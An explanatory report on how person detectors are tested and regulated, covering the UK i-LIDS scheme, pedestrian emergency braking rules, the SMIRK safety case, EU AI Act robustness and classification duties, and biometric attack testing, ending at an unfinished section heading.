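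An operator who replaces this kind of software with a neural network may get fewer false alarms from foxes but become more vulnerable to printed patterns. The operator could keep a simple motion detector running alongside the network. This is more practical in a sterile zone, where hardly anything large should be moving, than in a street.

Distance would also have helped the systems. People in the footage took up about 10 to 30 per cent of the picture's height, or 58 to 173 pixels. A 40-centimetre board on a man 1.8 metres tall would have been 13 to 38 pixels high. The printed 2019 pattern already failed at 4.5 metres in tests by Cheng and colleagues, so it would probably have done little at the far end of the zone. An all-over garment might do better, but nobody appears to have tested one on i-LIDS footage.

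An i-LIDS approval was therefore a reasonable basis for buying a system to alert guards at a site similar to the ones in the footage. Even with an approved system, the lack of an alarm was not enough for police to conclude that nobody had crossed the fence, especially if the suspect could have prepared for the cameras.

### What the British authorities test now

In *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, a government web page now withdrawn, CAST announced that it would stop distributing the footage on 30 November 2014. BRE, a private test house, continued to offer sterile-zone evaluations for a fee. CAST had already stopped offering evaluations for tracking people across several cameras, for lack of submissions.

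The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which succeeded CPNI, later took over the programme. According to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, the programme has since shut down, and NPSA planned to consult until April 2025 on a replacement. BRE did not name a replacement.

NPSA publishes the catalogue of approved equipment. Its *Detection Systems* page has listed video analysis products from companies including Honeywell, Ipsotek and Securiton. Another NPSA entry, for a Digital Barriers product, named the sterile zone, the recording role and version 5.0 of the software. A buyer should check which version the testers examined, because a later one may contain a different detector. A product missing from the catalogue has not necessarily failed, since NPSA chooses what to test and accepts products only during limited periods.

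NPSA also evaluates other equipment for detecting intruders at a perimeter. Its *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes*, last updated in December 2023, lists five types of system, none of which is video analysis. Only systems mounted on a fence or other barrier were open to new submissions. A patterned shirt would not help an intruder evade a sensor attached to a fence, because the sensor doesn't depend on what the intruder looks like.

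These evaluations measure detection and false alarm rates, and the trials last about 250 days. If a system ran throughout without a false alarm, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that its average false alarm rate was below one in 83 days. The 24 hours of i-LIDS footage were too short to support such a claim. NPSA then assigns the system one of three classes, based on how capable an attacker it can resist. It discloses the classes only to government and critical infrastructure sites.

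A successful evaluation is valid for two years. Four to six months before it expires, the manufacturer engages a test laboratory and gives it a list of changes to the product. The laboratory recommends how much re-testing the product needs, if any, and NPSA decides. Reviewing changes this way would be useful for person detectors, because their manufacturers can retrain the network in a software update. Even a small update can introduce new weaknesses without changing anything a buyer would notice.

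NPSA has a separate scheme, CAPSS, for the cyber security of cameras, video management systems and other networked security devices. CAPSS is relevant to digital attacks because a well-protected camera makes the video stream harder to reach, but it does not measure how well a detector finds people.

The nearest technical successor to i-LIDS is *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (IEC, 2026), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for testing and grading software that analyses surveillance video. It reuses the i-LIDS definition of the sterile zone and adds levels of difficulty for conditions such as night, camera shake and partly hidden targets. It also describes how to use an LED screen as a test target, which makes it possible to test cameras with built-in software. The screen has the same drawbacks as the one in Bagley and colleagues' patch experiments.

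IEC leaves product approval to independent bodies. Neither the headings in its standard nor NPSA's public descriptions of its perimeter schemes mention adversarial inputs. NPSA provides the detailed standards only on request, so they may include attacks that it prefers not to publicise.

A test like i-LIDS could include such attacks without a new method. The actors, who already crawl and roll, could repeat their crossings in adversarial clothes, and the testers could keep the patterns secret, as CAST did with its footage. For the highest class of attacker, the testers would have to design the clothes to fool the specific detector under test.

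## Pedestrian emergency braking: track tests and a safety case

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras, often with radar, to look for an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver does not. Car regulators judge its pedestrian detection by the result of a track test, in which testers put a dummy in the car's path and check whether the car hits it. The testers do not assess the detector's boxes or confidence scores.

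In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted such a test in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which covers new cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kilograms. The European Union, Japan and others apply UN Regulation No. 152, which contains a similar but milder test.

### A dummy in front of a car

The American rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the car to warn its driver and then brake without touching the dummy. In the test scenarios, an adult dummy crosses the road, stands in the lane or walks along it, and a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The dummies follow a 2018 international standard for pedestrian targets, which NIST lists among the documents the rule incorporates.

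| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 10 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario | 20 to 60 km/h |
| Light | Daylight (at least 2,000 lux) and darkness (at most 0.2 lux) | Daylight |
| Runs | No fixed number | Two, and a third if one fails |
| To pass | No contact in any run | No contact at lower speeds, a reduced impact speed at higher ones |
| Who decides before sale | The manufacturer | An approval authority |

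The right-hand column describes the early versions of the UN regulation, which later amendments have tightened in places.

A car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road needs about 16 metres to stop, so to avoid all contact it must start braking at least 0.9 seconds before it would reach the dummy. A dummy moving at a walking pace of 5 km/h covers 1.3 metres in that time. If it is on course to meet the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide, it is still about 40 centimetres outside the car's path when braking must start. The system therefore has to predict where the dummy is going as well as detect it.

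The test conditions leave large gaps. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux and dark tests at most 0.2, about the light of a full moon. A lit street at night has perhaps 10 or 20 lux, so the American tests never reproduce the light in which many people cross a city road. NHTSA also doesn't test in rain or fog, or when the car is heading into a low sun. The sensors must be clean, and nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path unless the scenario includes it. In the dark, the testers use the low beams and the high beams separately, so a car can't pass using its high beams alone.

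Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). By its figures, a pedestrian hit at up to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury, a 4 per cent chance of a moderate one and a 1 per cent chance of a serious injury or worse. It estimated that allowing such contact would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. Surveillance tests rarely base their pass marks on estimates of harm. The Home Office, for example, did not derive its i-LIDS weights from the harm that a miss or a false alarm would cause.

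### How many runs a car may fail

Manufacturers also wanted a car to pass if it avoided the dummy in, for example, five runs out of seven. They argued that performance varies from run to run and that the American standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts. NHTSA rejected this too and set no limit on how many times it may test a car.

The choice of rule makes a large difference. The table shows how often three hypothetical cars would pass a single scenario under each rule, if their runs were independent. The last column assumes that NHTSA chose seven runs.

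| True chance of hitting the dummy in a run | Five of seven | UN rule: two runs and one possible repeat | No contact in seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 93% |
| 5% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 70% |
| 20% | 85% | 90% | 21% |

A car that hits one dummy in five would usually pass under either of the lenient rules. The UN regulation also allows no more than 10 per cent of all the pedestrian runs to fail. The car would probably exceed that limit over many scenarios, although it could pass any one of them.

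The manufacturers' complaint is also reasonable. A car that hits the dummy once in 100 runs is very good, but it would fail about 7 per cent of seven-run tests, and more if NHTSA added runs. To be confident of passing, a manufacturer needs a system much better than seven runs without contact could prove. Even ten runs without contact are consistent with a true collision rate as high as 26 per cent, by the same calculation as for i-LIDS.

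NHTSA accepts that real roads also vary in ways a standard cannot test efficiently. It used its estimates of this variation to calculate the rule's benefits, but not to set the pass criterion.

### A manufacturer's declaration or an authority's approval

In the United States, the manufacturer declares that its car meets every standard, a process called self-certification, and no authority approves the car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can then buy the car, test it and require a recall if it fails. Under the UN system, a manufacturer presents a representative car to an approval authority or to a test laboratory that works for one. If the car passes, the authority approves the type, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept its decision.

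Approval gives a buyer an independent result before anybody drives the car. Under self-certification, the manufacturer knows less about what a later test will involve, because NHTSA can choose any speed within the range and repeat the run as often as it likes, so it is harder to tune a car to a few known runs. A police force buying a detector could combine the two by asking for an independent test before purchase and keeping the right to run further tests afterwards under conditions it chooses.

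### A deadline that may move to 2031

The American rule is law, but manufacturers do not have to comply yet. In August 2026, the legal text set a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years. The proposal was open to public comment for 60 days, although the headline of the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled.

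NHTSA's reason for the delay was that, in preliminary tests, 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. In 2024, the agency had been more optimistic, citing an American insurance industry test in which the share of cars that always avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h rose from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year. That was good evidence of progress in detecting cars, but it provided little evidence about detecting people in the dark.

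The agency now worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them, according to a passage of its notice reproduced in *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued over the rule in January 2025. It considers the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court suspended the case in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

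Others think the delay will lead to more deaths. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, though these figures include collisions between cars.

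### Braking when nobody is there

A more sensitive system misses fewer people but brakes needlessly more often. Volkswagen argued that a pedestrian may stop or turn aside after the car has begun to brake, and that the driver behind may then hit the car. The Alliance calculated that in one scenario with a hidden pedestrian, the car would have to react within 0.35 seconds, which is faster than a human driver behind it could react.

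NHTSA replied that the manufacturers had no data showing that unnecessary braking would become more common, though the agency had no data showing otherwise. It conceded that it could not estimate how often such braking occurs, and assumed in its calculations that the rate would not change. It considered the benefits, at 17 to 21 times the costs, large enough to outweigh a modest increase.

The rule contains two tests for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between parked cars. In both, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Neither test includes anything that looks like a person, such as a life-size poster at a bus stop. A car could therefore pass both and still brake for a pattern designed to make its detector detect a person who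 isn't there.

NHTSA leaves other cases to its power to investigate defects and order recalls. It argues that the situations vary too much for a fixed test, and that manufacturers have already recalled cars for braking without cause. These investigations start with reports from drivers and can be slow. Land Line describes a 2023 investigation into Freightliner trucks, which are too heavy for FMVSS 127 to cover. It followed 18 complaints that the trucks had braked with no obstacle on the road, some stopping completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open more than three years later.

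### Reflective clothes that hide a pedestrian

The standard adult dummy wears a dark shirt and blue trousers. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an experiment that varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. The researchers drove three vehicles from the 2023 model year at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road. They compared dark clothing with reflective clothing, including strips like those on road workers' uniforms.

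| Car | Result over the whole experiment |
|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Hit the dummy in 84% of runs |
| Mazda CX-5 | Hit the dummy in 88% of runs |
| Subaru Forester | Hit the dummy once |

These totals combine different clothes and lighting, so they do not measure the effect of the clothes alone. When outfits are compared, reflective strips did not help the Honda and the Mazda, although they make a walker much easier for a human driver to see. IIHS concluded that such clothing could make people invisible to some braking systems. A plausible explanation is that the strips shine brightly in the headlights while the rest of the body stays dark, so the camera records a few separate bright lines instead of the human outline the detector was trained to recognize.

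The experiment does not show that cars which meet FMVSS 127 would fail similarly. The rule didn't apply to these cars, and two of them hit the dummy so often at night that they would probably fail its dark tests. But a car could brake perfectly for the standard dummy in its dark shirt and still fail to brake for a road worker wearing reflective strips, because neither regulation tests reflective clothing. A daylight test, such as the one in the early UN regulation, would not reveal the problem, since the strips shine only when headlights hit them.

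People wear the strips to be seen, whereas the adversarial clothing in the Tsinghua experiments was designed to deceive a detector. The strips' effect is more worrying for road safety than that of a computed pattern, because many people who work beside traffic at night wear them. The Subaru's result shows that a manufacturer can avoid this weakness in camera-based braking, but a buyer comparing test results could not tell which manufacturer had done so.

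Despite such gaps, these systems prevent accidents. An earlier IIHS study compared the crash records of cars with and without pedestrian braking. It found that the braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, but found no difference on unlit roads at night. The study counted real crashes, so its results reflect the clothes people were actually wearing.

### SMIRK: an argument that a detector is safe enough

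A track test shows that a car passed certain runs, but not why anyone should expect it to do well elsewhere. A safety case is meant to supply that reason. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built their own pedestrian braking system, SMIRK, which exists only in a driving simulator, and published it together with its safety case.

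The argument starts with narrow operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straight, level country road, in daylight and good weather, with at most one pedestrian present. The researchers chose such a simple setting so that they could complete the argument, since covering all roads and all weather would have needed far more evidence than they could collect.

SMIRK makes its decision in four steps:

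1. The radar reports an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds.
2. A YOLOv5 detector examines the camera image for a person.
3. A separate check compares the image with those used in training, and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
4. If the detector has found a person and the check has not rejected the image, the car brakes.

At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. This fits the distance of 80 metres that appears in most of the requirements on the detector:

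| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93% |
| Miss rate within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% |
| Misses over time | At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences |
| Error in the person's position | At most 50 centimetres |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second |

The requirement on consecutive images would expose clustered misses, which an ordinary miss rate does not show. If misses came in clusters, the detector could satisfy the 7 per cent limit and still lose a pedestrian for half a second at a time. Even if the detector missed 7 per cent of images at random, only about 96 per cent of five-image sequences would contain no more than one miss. The random miss rate would have to fall to about 3 per cent for that share to reach 99 per cent.

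The limit on false detections would not be strict enough by itself. At 10 images per second, a rate of 0.1 per cent means one false detection every 100 seconds, which drivers would not tolerate if each one triggered the brakes. SMIRK relies on the radar to make unnecessary braking far rarer, because the detector can trigger the brakes only when the radar has also found something in the way.

Borg and colleagues then required the images used in training and testing to be relevant to the operating conditions, complete enough to cover the variation within them, balanced between different cases and accurately labelled. For example, images of a motorway would not be relevant, and a collection without children would not be complete. They produced all the images in the simulator, which let them vary a pedestrian's position and direction systematically and label each image exactly. They also kept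 a separate set for the final verification, for much the same reason that CAST kept its i-LIDS evaluation footage secret.

Each of these pieces in turn supports the top claim, that the detector meets its safety requirements within the stated conditions. The claim holds if the requirements are strict enough to prevent the hazards, the images represent the conditions, the trained detector meets the requirements on images it has not seen, and the whole system still works when the detector runs inside the simulated car. The argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. A critic can dispute any one of these points without disputing the rest, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a single test score.

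The main weakness for practical use is that a simulator generated both the training and the test images, so the evidence does not show that SMIRK would recognise a real person on a real road. Borg and colleagues don't claim that it would. In the clothing experiments, simulated results were a poor guide to real-world performance.

### How SMIRK treats an unfamiliar image

The check in step 3 uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network learns to do this from the training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and dissimilar ones badly. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the image as unfamiliar and doesn't brake.

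This choice deliberately prioritises avoiding unnecessary braking. SMIRK assists a driver who remains responsible for stopping. If it misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, provided he doesn't rely on it, but braking hard on an empty road creates a new danger. The researchers were therefore particularly concerned about objects that are not people but might trigger the detector.

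However, the check could endanger a person in unusual clothing. A man in a reflective jacket or an adversarial shirt might look unlike anything in the training images, and SMIRK could then reject the image even though the detector had found him. An attacker could therefore prevent braking either by fooling the detector or by making himself look strange enough to fail the check.

The safety case does not address such an attacker. One requirement is that the detector recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, which, read literally, would include a person in an adversarial shirt. But the evidence for meeting this requirement comes from a small set of simulated people in ordinary clothes. The digital patch of Lapid and colleagues worked well against another YOLOv5 detector, so there is no reason to assume that SMIRK's detector would resist such a patch. Adding an attacker to the safety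 case would require a threat model and an adaptive attack on the detector and the familiarity check together.

### What police could borrow from car safety

The most useful practice to copy from FMVSS 127 is stating the operating conditions in numbers, including the light, the weather, the speed and the state of the sensors. A police force could do the same for a detector in a public square by giving ranges for the light level, camera height, distance and crowd density. If an incident happened outside those ranges, a court would know that the published miss rate did not apply. The force would need its own limits, because many surveillance cameras work under street lighting and the American limits would exclude the conditions that matter most.

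Physical tests with dummies would also be worth adopting. A dummy, like Bagley and colleagues' cardboard figures, lets the tester change only the clothes, and on a motorised platform it can also cross the same spot at the same speed 100 times. The IIHS experiment is a reason to start with ordinary garments such as raincoats, uniforms and reflective jackets, and then add adversarial patterns.

American cars must also warn the driver when the braking system detects a fault or an obstructed sensor. Some cameras already give a similar warning when somebody covers the lens. This would not help against a patterned shirt, because the camera and the detector both appear to be working normally. A familiarity check like SMIRK's might help, but police would need to reverse its effect. SMIRK's check suppresses a detection when the image is unfamiliar, which in an alert system would help an intruder avoid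 notice. An unfamiliar image should instead go to an officer for review, since a needless look at the screen takes little time.

Incident reports are harder to transfer to surveillance. When a car hits a pedestrian, the collision usually leaves an injured person, a damaged car and a police report, none of which depends on the detector. A driver also notices when the car brakes for no reason. But when a surveillance detector misses somebody, nobody may ever find out. Police would have to look for misses themselves, for example by sending colleagues across the watched area at unannounced times and checking whether the system reported them.

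A recall of a police detector would also have to cover past searches. Correcting a car's software should make the car brake properly from then on. But if police learned that a detector had been missing people in reflective jackets for a year, updating it would fix only future searches. They would also have to find the cases in which somebody had relied on an empty result, and search that footage again. They could do this only if they had kept the footage and recorded which version of the detector they used.

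The largest difference between emergency braking and police cameras is that pedestrians usually want cars to see them. A car regulator can therefore learn a lot from average crash rates, and can reasonably deal with reflective clothing before adversarial clothing. Police can't rely on averages as much, because the people they most want to detect may have prepared to evade the cameras.

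## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to resist adversarial inputs

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, explicitly mentions deliberate attacks. Car regulators' tests of braking systems, by contrast, use dummies and do not simulate attempts to fool the car. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its strictest technical requirements on systems for uses it classifies as high-risk. Most of these requirements fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The deployer, such as a police force, has separate duties when it uses the system.

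### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to calculate it in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system.

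Article 15(4) requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people. Article 15(5) requires it to resist outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses. The provider must take measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack. Some corrupt the system before installation, through the training images or pre-trained components. Others use adversarial examples, which the law describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

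This description covers both a printed shirt and an altered video stream. It doesn't mention computation, so it arguably also covers a burglar who crawls under a blanket because he expects the detector to look for upright people. It doesn't cover a worker whose reflective strips happen to confuse a detector, because she wears them to be seen, so her case belongs under the fourth paragraph.

Machine learning researchers use the word "robustness" for both problems, as Nolte et al. explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but the Act puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The difference could matter for benchmarks. The paragraph of Article 15 that tells the Commission to encourage them lists accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. The Act therefore provides a clearer legal basis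 for benchmarks that test detectors in fog than for those that test them against adversarial patterns on clothing.

The larger difficulty is that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no numerical threshold. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of people in ordinary clothes and 60 per cent of people in clothes designed to fool it. The provider could argue that this is appropriate because no available defence does much better and guards also patrol the site. An authority could reply that it is not appropriate because the provider never tried adversarial training.

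A provider could also add a defence that has no effect. Two of the nine defences in Zhang and colleagues' clothing experiments did not change the miss rate, yet either would nominally be a measure against adversarial examples. Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and want their analysis to inform the standards and measurement methods that are meant to supply the missing detail.

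### A detector that identifies nobody

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Some are safety-related parts of regulated products such as lifts, and the rest have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so a use missing from it is not high-risk under Annex III, however dangerous an error might be.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list of high-risk uses. They are not binding, and the Commission's later overview, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still calls them a draft. Under the guidelines, classification depends on the purpose that the provider states for the system, and a use stays on the list even if an officer checks every alert.

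The first area is biometrics. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces its three entries, which cover remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Remote identification means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their face, gait or other bodily features with a database. A plain person detector does not make this comparison.

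The European Commission excludes several kinds of person detection from this entry, including thermal cameras that count train passengers, cameras that warn a driver of people on the track, and drones that search a forest for lost people. It also excludes software that follows a person across several cameras by jacket colour and body outline, provided the software does not extract or match biometric features.

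Police searches of recorded video get similar treatment. The Commission excludes software that sorts seized files by whether they show a child, and software that traces people and objects through footage of a crime scene. The second kind may compare faces within that footage, as long as it does not match them against an outside database. The Commission reasons that neither kind establishes anyone's identity. But an investigator who uses a detector to skip the empty hours of a recording relies heavily on it not missing anyone, because he never watches the parts where it found nobody.

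### A perimeter alarm

A perimeter alarm may be high-risk under the second area, critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission adds that the operator's government must have formally identified the operator as critical. It gives camera systems that protect the perimeter of an electricity site as an example of a high-risk use.

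The same camera and detector are not high-risk at a warehouse. At a nuclear power station, whether they are high-risk may depend on which part of the site they protect, because the entry excludes nuclear energy production but can include the station's electrical equipment.

Other passages in the draft are hard to reconcile with the electricity example. The Commission states that a component designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties is not a safety component. Read literally, this excludes every intruder alarm. The Commission also places patrol robots in heating plants outside the list because they can only detect problems and not intervene, which is also true of a camera that alerts a guard.

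Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An operator who adds a fence sensor would make the site safer against someone whose patterned shirt fools the camera's detector. But the sensor might also support an argument that the detector is no longer a safety component and need not meet Article 15.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition in July 2026, after the Commission wrote the draft. According to its introductory recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, but not if it serves only convenience, automation or efficiency. An alarm against saboteurs seems to fit the new wording, though a manufacturer who advertised the same product as a way to save on guards might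 argue otherwise.

### A crowd counter and other police software

The law enforcement entry in Annex III covers only five uses: assessing who may become a victim of crime, running polygraphs and similar tools, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing whether somebody will offend, and profiling people during an investigation. A program that counts people in a square does none of these. The European Commission confirms that the entry does not cover software that uses crowd density to predict dangerous areas at a mass event, as long as the software does not profile individuals.

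Software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance is also outside the law enforcement entry. This exclusion probably covers much of what the Berlin police want at Kottbusser Tor. Yet the Commission classifies a body camera as high-risk if it uses gait, posture and facial analysis to flag an "aggressive posture" and judge whether somebody is likely to fight, because the system then infers an emotion. A fighting stance and an aggressive posture are similar enough that a manufacturer could choose the description with the lighter duties.

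The border control entry is worded more broadly, covering systems for "detecting" people as well as recognising or identifying them. A thermal camera that looks for people crossing a border at an unauthorised place is therefore high-risk, although a similar camera that looks for trespassers on a railway line is outside the biometrics entry.

### A detector that feeds face recognition

Some systems first detect people and then search for their faces in a police database. The European Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision about an individual as a single system. A provider that configures the stages to work together for a listed use therefore cannot avoid the rules by selling them as separate modules. The detector must then meet Article 15 as part of the whole system. This makes technical sense because the later stages may never examine a person the detector misses.

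Providers can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. They must document their reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine them for misusing the exemption. The exemption does not cover a component whose output materially shapes the result of a combined high-risk system, so a person detector may not qualify even if its task looks preparatory.

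A police force might instead buy a general-purpose detector and connect it to face recognition. If this changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats the force as the provider, with all the provider's duties. The Act also prohibits law enforcement from using live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

The Act also limits how far police may rely on remote identification systems when they search recorded footage. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on somebody solely because the system produced a match, and they must record each use in the case file. No similar rule applies to a system that only detects people. The restriction also covers only decisions against a person, so it would not stop an investigator from dropping a line of inquiry because the software found nobody.

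The table shows where the main uses fall under the draft guidelines, and who would check a system before it goes on sale or into service.

| Use of the detector | Area of Annex III | High-risk? | Who checks conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter alarm at a critical electricity site | Critical infrastructure | Yes | The provider |
| Perimeter alarm at a warehouse | None | No | Nobody under these rules |
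| Crowd counter used by police | None | No | Nobody under these rules |
| Search of crime-scene footage for people | None | No | Nobody under these rules |
| Thermal search for unauthorised border crossings | Border control | Yes | The provider |
| Part of remote face recognition for police | Biometrics | Yes | A public authority, or the provider if it fully applies the relevant standards |

### Who checks, and when a provider may check itself

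Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone has to assess whether it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives two procedures. Under internal control, the provider checks its own system. Under the second procedure, a notified body, an organisation officially authorised to do such assessments, examines the provider's quality management and technical documents.

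Providers of systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III use internal control. The company that sells a perimeter alarm for a substation therefore decides for itself whether the alarm resists adversarial inputs well enough. Authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to test the alarm before it is sold.

Biometric systems face stricter rules. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards that the EU published without relevant restrictions, or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt instead. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and it must be the data protection authority or a similarly independent body.

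Such a body may be good at judging whether a database is lawful, but it probably lacks a test site with cameras and people who can design and make adversarial clothing for an unfamiliar detector. It could hire a laboratory, and a notified body may run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. The procedure centres on documents, though, so an attack test takes place only if somebody sees a need for one.

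Harmonised standards could even reduce outside scrutiny. A provider of police face recognition has to go to the authority for assessment until the standards exist, but can then assess itself if it applies them in full. If the standards required providers only to consider adversarial inputs, a system could reach the police without anyone outside the company having attacked it.

The Commission can also require outside assessment for areas 2 to 8 through a delegated act, a legal measure that does not need a new law. This could require an independent assessment of the substation's alarm, but not of the crowd counter, which is not on the list. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the Commission's page still showed the earlier text afterwards.

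### New dates and unfinished standards

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

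Systems already on the market when the rules take effect may have longer to comply. The Act largely exempts them until their design changes significantly, and it originally gave those for public authorities until August 2030. Cuatrecasas reports that the Omnibus clarified this grace period, and one unit sold before the deadline can apparently qualify later units of the same model for it. For several years after 2027, police could therefore be using face recognition that has never had to meet Article 15.

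The duties were delayed mainly because the standards were late. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the Commission's request, that turns the legal requirements into technical steps. If a provider follows it, its system is presumed to comply with the law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement should give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin. The European Union also blames the late creation of national assessment bodies.

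The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are working on two documents, one on accuracy and robustness and the other on cybersecurity. There is no sign that either will set a test or a pass mark for adversarial clothing. The documents must cover every high-risk use, from marking exams to guarding substations, so they are more likely to require providers to define the threats to their systems, choose suitable tests and record the results. An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use mathematical proofs to assess neural networks, but it also sets no minimum result.

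A pass mark for person detectors would have to be set in a document specifically about them. The IEC standard for video surveillance, which already uses the sterile zone scenario from i-LIDS, would be a natural place for it.

Britain is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The department asked whether the framework should also cover software that infers emotions or actions from the body, and software that recognises clothing, belongings or vehicles. A framework that broad might cover software that analyses behaviour, like that at Kottbusser Tor. A program that only marks where people are fits none of these descriptions well, so Britain could end up with much the same gap as the EU.

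### How laboratories attack biometric systems

Biometric security already has the kind of test that Article 15 lacks. Someone can try to pass a face check by holding a photograph or a silicone mask in front of the camera, which is called a presentation attack. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether software detects such attacks and how to report the results.

The laboratory first sorts its attacks into species. A species consists of objects made in the same way, such as masks cast from one material by one recipe. It presents each species many times and calculates an error rate:

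error rate = attacks accepted as genuine / attacks presented

It also measures how often the software rejects real users, since a system that rejected everybody would stop every attack. The results for each species stay separate because an average can hide a serious weakness. An invented test of a person detector shows why:

| Method | Walks | Undetected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, for comparison | 60 | 2 | 3% |
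| Crawling under a blanket | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Shirt with a published pattern | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Clothes computed for this detector | 60 | 33 | 55% |

The miss rate across the three attacks is 23 per cent, but the manufacturer could lower that figure by testing more attacks that hardly work. An operator needs the 55 per cent figure for the last attack, because an intruder would choose that one.

Laboratories also have to decide how much effort to put into their attacks. Many use an approach from Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that the attacker needs. They can rate the difficulty of finding an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it. This distinction suits adversarial clothing, which takes skill and computing power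 to design but only a printer and a tailor to copy.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark. Certification schemes and laboratories define the levels, for example by limiting the time and money for each species of attack instrument and setting a maximum error rate. If a manufacturer claims only that its product complies with the standard, a buyer learns that a laboratory followed the prescribed method, but not how difficult the attacks were or how many succeeded.

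A different document, the 2024 European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, covers attacks that bypass the camera by injecting video. In a remote identity check, for example, an attacker can make a phone pass a prepared deepfake to the software as if it came from the lens. The specification separates the injection method from the injected material, so a laboratory can test combinations of the two. A system may block a fake camera program and still accept the same deepfake by another route.

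### What would have to change for person detectors

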